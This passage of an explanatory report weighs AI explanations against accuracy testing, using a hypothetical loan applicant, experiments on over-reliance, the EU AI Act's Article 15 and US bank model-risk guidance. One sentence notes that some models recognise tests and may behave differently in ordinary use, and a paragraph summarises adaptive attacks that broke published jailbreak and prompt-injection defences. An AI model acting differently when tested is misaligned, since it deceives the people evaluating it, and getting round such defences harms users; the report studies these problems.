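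(In the first experiment people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more right answers in both experiments, but mostly didn't help them reject wrong ones. An ordinary one-sided explanation made people accept slightly more wrong answers, whereas sources and two-sided arguments made them accept fewer.

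In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read written reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to written reasoning than the paper's conclusion, which is that written reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be chance.

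Predictions about people are closer to Ana's case. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people saw GPT-4o's predictions while judging whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Written explanations didn't significantly change people's accuracy, however persuasive they were. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the model more often than predictions alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions.

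### Why wrong answers with reasons are convincing

People seem to read an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the AI had justified its answers. Right and wrong answers both averaged 5.5 with explanations and less than 3 without them. When an answer was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of participants likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In the exam experiment, participants thought the after-the-fact arguments were the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them.

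Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy was 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

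The effort of checking also affects whether people catch a model's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the downsides of trusting it. Long explanations take more effort to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described models' written reasoning as too long, repetitive and badly structured. In the sources experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never made even the effort of clicking a link. If over-reliance comes partly from such calculations, a bank can reduce it by making checks easier or by rewarding officers who make them.

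### When explanations make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Finding the route might take several minutes, but if the AI draws it, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. People can't check a forecast this way from a list of the features that influenced it. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks, including one on lending. Explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations produced no clear gain of this kind. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known.

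On this view, an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to catching mistakes in individual cases. If a bank made its SHAP scores perfectly stable and accurate, that would help Ana and a court, but its loan officers might be no better at spotting a wrong forecast.

The most favorable recent result for explanations fits the theory. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% of the answers were right. People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw the model's explanation scored 72.5%. They accepted more right answers (89% against 62%) and corrected more wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Explanations therefore passed both halves of the test, though participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. A reader can check a logical argument line by line but can't check a credit forecast that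 way. The groups had only 20 people each, and Bansal's team had found no benefit from short expert-written explanations on LSAT questions. When Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations, people scored 55.5%, so the quality or length of the text may matter a lot.

Among doctors, the results vary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI predictions and 82.7% accurate when they also had explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the gain from the map wasn't significant. A dermatologist can check the skin for a feature named in an explanation, while a saliency map requires more guesswork. That may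 explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

Explanations may also help people notice things they would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive texts. They added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained hardly anything they couldn't already see.

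An officer can check that the missed payment is Ana's by comparing the name and date of birth on the record with those on her application. An explanation that names the missed payment makes this check quick, so it could expose a wrong input. It can't expose a wrong forecast, because the officer can't verify that Ana won't repay. The experiment with sources is the closest evidence, and it suggests that the bank shouldn't rely on officers choosing to check. The bank could require them to confirm the one or two inputs that mattered most before they refuse anyone.

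### Do accuracy figures and uncertainty displays work better?

Anyone who wants to replace explanations with evidence of performance has to put that evidence through the same test. A general accuracy figure helps little with the second half, because it doesn't show the officer which outputs are wrong. It could help the officer decide how far to trust the model overall, but in the experiments Buijsman describes, people hardly adjusted to stated accuracy.

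A measure of uncertainty for each case is more promising because it can help the officer see which predictions to check. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of information improved decisions compared with a prediction alone. They found no such improvement in a later experiment that tested written explanations on cases from the same set.

Other results are less encouraging. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. Studies summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026) found that highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and didn't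 reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an uncertainty display made users less confident in their decisions, and its design had no significant effect on how much of the AI's advice they accepted.

Few experiments directly compare explanations with displays of the AI's confidence, and neither is consistently better. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added no benefit once people could see the AI's confidence, which favours the simpler confidence display. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 people on visual puzzles and found no significant difference between showing the answer alone and adding an explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option. On their LSAT questions, explanations led to clearly higher scores than probabilities did. People who saw probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly below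 those who saw only the answer.

A bank could also use uncertainty to decide who handles a case, instead of showing it to officers. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. People who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves were 60.5% accurate. The calculation was done afterwards on the same people's answers, so a fresh test might show a smaller gain. Ana's bank could use such a rule to give its officers more time for doubtful applications. But the rule wouldn't help Ana if the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else, because a false record can produce a very confident score.

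## Can reliability and robustness be proved well enough to rely on?

Tests can prove that a system rarely fails, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can prove, and the proof covers only conditions like those in the test. Explanation software often misdescribes a model, and people often use even accurate explanations poorly. Test results are a good replacement for explanations only if they are more dependable.

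### What a test without failures proves

Suppose Ana's bank wants to show that its system almost never attaches one customer's records to another customer's application, as it may have done with her missed payment. Staff check n applications by hand and find no mix-ups. The true rate of mix-ups could still be above zero, because the applications they checked may have contained none by chance.

Let p be the true rate. If the applications are independent of each other, each one has a chance of 1 − p of being free of mix-ups, and the chance that all n are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

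(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If staff make n checks and find no mix-ups, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean checks, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If staff find a single mix-up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the bank needs about 47,000 checks to make the same claim.

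The result is much weaker for small groups. Suppose 0.5% of applicants share a full name with another customer. The 30,000 checks then include only 150 of them, and 3/150 is 2%, so the system could be mixing up the records of 1 in 50 of these people. That is compatible with the overall figure, since 2% of 0.5% is 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 within this group too, the bank would need 30,000 applicants with shared names, and it would have to wait for about six million applications to find them. (It could also invent test applications, but then it would have to show that they resemble real ones.)

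The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a faulty data feed causes mix-ups for whole days at a time, 30,000 applications from ten days may be closer to ten trials than to 30,000. The bank also has to count every test it runs, including the failures. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers test 20 such versions, each on fresh data, and report only the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

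Wrong forecasts are too common for the bank to rely on a test with no failures, so it has to estimate how often they occur. If 80% of 30,000 borrowers who scored 0.80 repaid, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. For a group of 150 with the same repayment rate, it is more than six points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 86%.

### Right once and right every time

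A model that is right on one try may be wrong on the next, or on a slightly different question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

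The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which required consistency. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try accuracy but managed 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question exposes the occasional errors. Testers need more varied questions to find the consistent ones, and close variants are surprisingly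 useful for this. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one of them.

A model's reliability also depends on the settings it runs with. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If a bank tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, the test results no longer apply to the system it is using.

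The 86% comes only from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and more than half of the questions involve images, which cause most of the errors. It therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail at ordinary work. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, even after the researchers had dropped the questions that people found hardest. Still, a bank that uses a model to read scanned payslips should test it repeatedly on many versions of the same payslip.

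Some models also recognise tests, which weakens the evidence because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### When conditions change

A sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, is a well-known example of a tested model failing outside its test conditions. The model warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

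Distribution shift probably explains only part of the gap. The evaluators also defined sepsis by clinical criteria, while Epic had relied partly on billing codes, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. But a different alert level would not have changed the 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

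In April 2020, Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because Covid-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. The software was the same as before. No test on patients from 2019 could have revealed this problem, however many patients it included.

Conditions can also change less dramatically. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how its images look. It also describes feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. If Ana's bank refuses nearly everyone with a short employment history, its next set of data on past borrowers will contain hardly any of them, and the next model will have little chance to learn that many would have repaid.

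### Models that tie in testing

Ordinary test data may not reveal which of two models will perform better in new conditions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photos, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded photos, such as pixelated ones. Similarly, models that detect eye disease in retinal scans performed about equally well on scans from camera types in the training data, but differed more on scans from a type that was missing from it.

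D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification, because the training data and the usual accuracy test don't determine which of many possible rules the model learns. (Equally accurate models can also give the same applicant different results, which is a separate problem for anyone contesting a decision.) For a regulator, underspecification means a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the bank retrains its model with the same method and data, it should run the stress tests again, even if the overall accuracy hasn't changed.

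### When attackers choose the inputs

The rule of three assumes that the inputs in the test and in use are drawn at random from the same population, but an attacker chooses inputs that make the system fail. If the bank's model wrongly approves 1 in 100,000 random applications, it has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30,000 without any such error. A fraudster who finds one application that the model wrongly approves can reuse it hundreds of times.

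Tests with simulated attacks help only if the testers are as inventive as real attackers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking a language model into breaking its rules or following instructions hidden in a document. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original results may well have been correct for the attacks the developers tried.

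### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A model can also pass every accuracy test because the tests measure the wrong outcome. Many US hospitals used an algorithm to choose which patients with complex health needs would get extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients but underestimated the needs of Black patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the algorithm predicted lower costs for them.

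If the scores had reflected illness equally well for Black and white patients, the share of Black patients among those referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. More test data on costs would only have confirmed that the algorithm predicted costs well. The researchers found the fault by comparing its scores with patients' actual health. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced by 84% the amount by which Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

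Testing worked here, but someone first had to ask what the score represented. A statement that the algorithm predicted costs would have been enough to prompt that question. A list of the inputs that most influenced one patient's score might not have prompted it, because past diagnoses and treatments look like sensible reasons for extra care.

Ana's bank could make a similar mistake if some branches record a late payment after three days and others after 30. A model that accurately predicts recorded late payments would then partly be predicting which branch a borrower uses.

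### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU's main reliability and robustness requirement for high-risk systems. The left and middle columns below summarise the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The right column draws mainly on Nolte and colleagues' analysis.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the lifecycle | Which level is appropriate, how much variation counts as consistent, and when the lifecycle starts |
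| 2 | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement | Which ones, and by when |
| 3 | The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used | Which metric the provider should choose |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backups and fail-safe plans can help to achieve this. Systems that keep learning in use must limit feedback loops that could bias them. | How this fits with the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1, and what providers must do about feedback loops in systems that don't keep learning |
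| 5 | The system must be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes protection against poisoned training data, poisoned components, deceptive inputs, theft of confidential data and "model flaws". | What a model flaw is, and whether staff training and other organisational measures are compulsory |

The biggest gap in Article 15 is that it doesn't set the levels a system must meet. A bank that has done 300 checks without finding an error can claim an error rate below 1 in 100, and a bank that has done 30,000 can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, but the article doesn't indicate which is enough for lending. Its first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and its fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating "as resilient as possible" as what "appropriate" means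 for robustness. But they add that the act lets providers balance its requirements against each other and leave some risk in place, as long as that risk is acceptable, so the stricter wording doesn't set a number either.

Developers' freedom to choose a metric is also a problem for robustness. They usually measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under difficult conditions, so a flattering accuracy metric can hide a large fall. Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers from its home region and 1,000 from a new region. In each group, 900 repaid and 100 defaulted.

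| | Home region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters the model would have refused | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Good borrowers the model would have refused | 50 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Correct decisions overall | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, so the bank could describe the model as robust. But in the new region it catches only half as many defaulters. A provider could satisfy the wording of paragraph 3 by publishing only the two overall accuracy figures.

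Requiring "consistent" performance is also a weak requirement if it only means low variation over time, which is how machine learning researchers often measure consistency. By that measure, a model that is right 60% of the time every month is very consistent.

Another difficulty is that the act regulates whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. Such a requirement would help Ana, because the component that matches records to customers can attach a stranger's missed payment to her file even if the scoring model works perfectly.

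*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single number can fill these gaps for every system, because robustness always means that a particular property of a system withstands a particular disturbance. A filter that keeps harmful videos away from children does little damage if it wrongly blocks a few good ones, so the provider should make sure that the videos it lets through are safe. A shop that wants to detect thieves may prefer more false alarms to missed thefts. The relevant disturbances also differ between systems. Makers of self-driving cars have to worry about deliberate attacks, which may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

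### The unfinished standards

The EU relies on technical standards to fill in such details. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a provider meets a requirement if it complies with the corresponding harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has accepted and published in the EU's Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has requested specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other areas.

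The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

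Standards on robustness and accuracy are among the least advanced. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, included draft standards on logging, transparency and human oversight as parts of a "trustworthiness framework", but no part on accuracy or robustness. The robustness project in *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the register of the German standards body DIN, began on 4 August 2026, as did a DIN project on accuracy. DIN had already opened a joint project on both subjects in May 2025. But a bank that has to comply by December 2027 still can't look up how much robustness is enough.

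Cybersecurity standards are further along. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft sent out for comment in May 2026, covers tests with poisoned data and deceptive inputs, assumptions about how much an attacker knows, and criteria for passing. It does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Where a technique isn't reasonably available, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because attacks change quickly, but it means two providers could follow the same standard and achieve quite different levels of protection.

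The standards may also be too general to show whether a system is robust. By 2025, the European bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as highly generic. It covers only neural networks and defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could establish. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, more specific ones for fields such as healthcare, and a shared collection of tests that experts keep up to date.

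The public can see little of how the standards are developed. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to standards, although the CJEU ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified access to four harmonised standards on product safety. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If test results are to replace reasons, people like Ana have a strong interest in knowing who decides what counts as a pass.

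### How a bank can get better evidence

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and reply that a test before release should only be the beginning. Four additions would help.

The bank can monitor the system in use, where every application is another trial under real conditions. Some warning signs appear long before anyone defaults. Many banks calculate a population stability index, which compares the scores of new applicants with those of the people in the original data:

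index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index adds up one term for each band of scores. Suppose 70% of applicants used to score above 0.50 and 30% below, and this month the split is 50–50. The first band contributes −0.20 × ln(0.50/0.70) = 0.07 and the second 0.20 × ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.10, for a total of 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.10 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 is a serious shift. The index shows that the applicants have changed, but the bank can't tell whether the model has become less accurate until repayments come in.

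Stress tests can answer some questions earlier. The bank could use the two questions from Tamponi and colleagues to make "the model is robust" a checkable claim, such as that the share of defaulters the model catches falls by no more than five percentage points when unemployment doubles. Such tests can also distinguish between models that perform equally well on ordinary data. However, they cover only the conditions someone thought to test. In 2019, for example, hardly any hospital was testing its software for a pandemic.

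Mathematical proofs can cover every input within a range, including inputs that nobody tried. Suppose one part of the bank's model calculates

score = 0.50 − 0.30 × max(0, d − 0.4)

where d is an applicant's debts divided by yearly income. Ana's d is 1.4, so she scores 0.20. If the bank is unsure of her exact income and knows only that d lies between 1.3 and 1.5, her score must lie between 0.17 and 0.23. No value in the range would get her the loan. Software can carry ranges like this through every layer of a neural network, although they tend to become wider at each layer until they are useless. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a notice from the British standards body, describes an international standard for such proofs, and ISO/IEC (2026) has drafted a companion on statistical methods.

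These guarantees are real but narrow. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method that could guarantee correct answers on 49% of photos in a standard test, however an attacker changed the pixels, provided the total change stayed below a small limit. The guarantee was statistical, with a tiny chance of error. Such a proof also doesn't establish that the starting data are right. If the missed payment isn't Ana's, the bank can still prove that small changes to the incorrect record would not alter her refusal.

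The last addition is a fallback, which Article 15 mentions explicitly. The system can send an application to a loan officer if the application is outside the tested range or if a second model disagrees with the first. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, however. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant, while they seldom failed the other three. Two models that each fail on 1 in 100 applications would both fail on only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but if they always fail together, the second adds no protection. The bank therefore needs to measure how often their errors coincide. Loan officers make different mistakes from software, but they are not good at noticing the software's mistakes.

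### When explanations find faults that tests miss

Explanations are most useful for finding faults when the test data contain the same distortion as the training data. In the classic example, a 1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

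Doctors knew it was dangerously wrong to treat asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The same pattern held in the test data, so a model that relied on it would score well. But a hospital that used the model to send patients with asthma home would have denied them the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural networks, because these might have learned the same pattern, or others like it that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and colleagues showed that a model with readable curves could expose such patterns with little or no loss of accuracy.

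An ordinary test could not have found this fault, because a hospital would have had to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to see how many died. Ana's bank could have a similar problem if its officers used to lend to people with missed payments only when a relative guaranteed the loan. These borrowers may have repaid unusually often, and a model without data on the guarantees could treat a missed payment as a sign that the borrower will repay. A loan officer looking at the model's curve for missed payments would notice within minutes that it slopes the wrong way.

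Post hoc explanations have also revealed faults of this kind. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to examine an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. For some photos, the maps highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photos in the dataset had one. The researchers confirmed the problem by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

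Such successes may make these methods look better than they are, because a copyright tag is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of post hoc explanation on models they had trained to rely on misleading signals. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted a misleading signal that the model wasn't using. A bank that used these methods to search for unknown faults could therefore miss real ones and waste time on false alarms.

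Other checks often take less work. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. Testing on those images was enough to reveal the problem, and heat maps then helped to explain it, since the networks could identify the hospital an image came from. To find out whether a model treats women and men differently, a bank can compare its error rates for each group, or change only the applicant's sex and run the model again. Arcuschin and colleagues used the second method to find biases that didn't appear in language models' reasoning.

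Reading the curves of an interpretable model takes so little effort that a bank should always do it. With an opaque model, it would usually make sense to start by testing it on outside data, checking results separately for each group and changing single inputs, then use post hoc explanations to investigate odd results. The bank can find some faults without examining the model. For example, it could catch many mix-ups like the possible one on Ana's file by comparing the date of birth on each credit record with the one on the application.

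## Have bank supervisors moved from explanation to performance?

Bank supervisors have moved some way towards performance, but most still want banks to understand the models they use. They have tested models for longer than most regulators, so their rules are a good place to see how much testing can do without explanation. But their aim is to keep banks solvent, and their guidance on models doesn't change Ana's right to reasons, which comes from credit and data protection law.

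### Two American texts

For 15 years, US banks validated their models under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

Under the 2011 text, banks had to document a model's "design, theory, and logic" and generally support them with published research and sound industry practice. This is easy for a scorecard, since an economist can explain why people who recently missed a payment are more likely to default. It is much harder for the model at Ana's bank, which learned combinations of hundreds of features, because no published research explains why those combinations should work.

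The 2026 text leaves room for such models. Validators still assess conceptual soundness, but the agencies accept that evaluating theory suits only some models. For others, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The agencies don't define interpretability measures, but tools like SHAP, which still offer a kind of explanation, would presumably count. Benchmarking, by contrast, compares a model's outputs with those of another model, which a bank can do without knowing how either one works.

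The new text comes closest here to accepting performance instead of explanation, but two models can agree and both be wrong. If Ana's bank trained both models on old loans that relatives had guaranteed, both might treat missed payments as a good sign. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

This tolerance has a precedent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the 2011 guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output changes) when an outside supplier kept its model's details secret. In Abiri's terms, the agencies made an allowance for proprietary opacity in 2011 and a similar one for complexity opacity in 2026.

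Other expectations changed too.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Document it and support it, generally with published research | Evaluate it where that is important; other assessments may be more practical |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the data |
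| Serious faults | Stop using the model, or use it only under very tight limits, until the bank has fixed them | Adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model may be warranted |
| Status | "Supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The agencies relaxed their expectations for both testing and theory. If they had meant to replace explanation with performance, they would probably have made the testing stricter. The change looks more like a general decision to give banks more discretion.

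### What validators do besides checking the theory

Both texts also call for outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge.

Back-testing, a common form of outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with results from a period that wasn't used to develop it. Suppose Ana's bank approved 10,000 loans with an average score of 0.95, so its model predicted that 5% of them, or 500, would default. If the prediction is right and defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, and the number of defaults would fall between roughly 457 and 543 in 95% of cases. If 600 borrowers default, the bank should find out why.

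According to the 2011 guidance, a model's predictions might miss because the model lacks an important factor, because it combines its inputs wrongly, or by chance. Validators need some idea of how the model works to tell these causes apart, so even the part of validation most purely about performance is easier with an explanation.

Monitoring continues these checks while the model is in use, as products, customers and markets change. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to verify that internal and external data were still accurate, which could catch a fault in the way Ana's bank matches credit records to customers. They told banks to track overrides too, which are cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. If overrides are common, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work. Tracking them makes good use of loan officers' judgement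 because it tests whether they are right to disagree with the model.

Effective challenge means criticism of a model by experts who are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The 2011 guidance says the staff who use a model can't do this alone because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on a low default rate has little reason to complain that the model turns away too many good borrowers.

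### The limits of the 2026 guidance

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, so supervisors can't act against a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads the bank to break the law or to operate in an unsafe or unsound way. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to some smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.

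The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If Ana's bank asked a language model to assess her application, the bank would have to use its own risk management practices to decide on suitable controls. The guidance's definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no basis in statistical or economic theory. If a manager made up the points on a scorecard, the scorecard might therefore fall outside the guidance, even though it could easily be worse than the bank's opaque model.

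The OCC also withdrew its own 2021 handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook covered whether a model's level of explainability was appropriate for its use, at least for models whose conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate. The same OCC bulletin rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. In April 2026, the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so their position may well change.

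### A proposal to accept opaque models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a more deliberate case for tolerating opacity in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. They reviewed guidelines on models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that these require explainability in practice even where they don't mention it. Directors must understand important models well enough to challenge them, developers must document assumptions and logic, and independent validators must judge whether the method is sound. These requirements are difficult to meet for a neural network with thousands of interacting parameters.

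The rules can also demand the most understanding of the models that are hardest to explain. Banks rate each model by risk and apply stricter checks to the riskier ones, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to get a high rating if the bank uses it for something important. The Emirati central bank goes further for models from outside suppliers, and treats a model as unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

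Explanation software solves only part of the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find in it the same inaccuracy and instability that newer experiments have found in SHAP and LIME, and they warn that a misleading explanation can look plausible. An explanation may also not hold for a wider population, and there is no accepted way to measure whether one is correct or complete. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several techniques at once, since a single technique may not reveal enough about a complex model.

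Insisting on explanations can also mean rejecting a more accurate forecast. The paper cites Dutch supervisors, who observed that capital rules require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive". But an AI model's estimate of credit risk is sometimes counterintuitive and still more accurate than a traditional model's.

Under the proposal, supervisors could first make developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", supervisors could then let the bank use it even though it falls short of the usual standard of explainability. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as closer human oversight, frequent stability tests (some of them by outsiders), and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. The bank would also have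 to be ready to quickly withdraw any model that could seriously harm customers or the bank itself.

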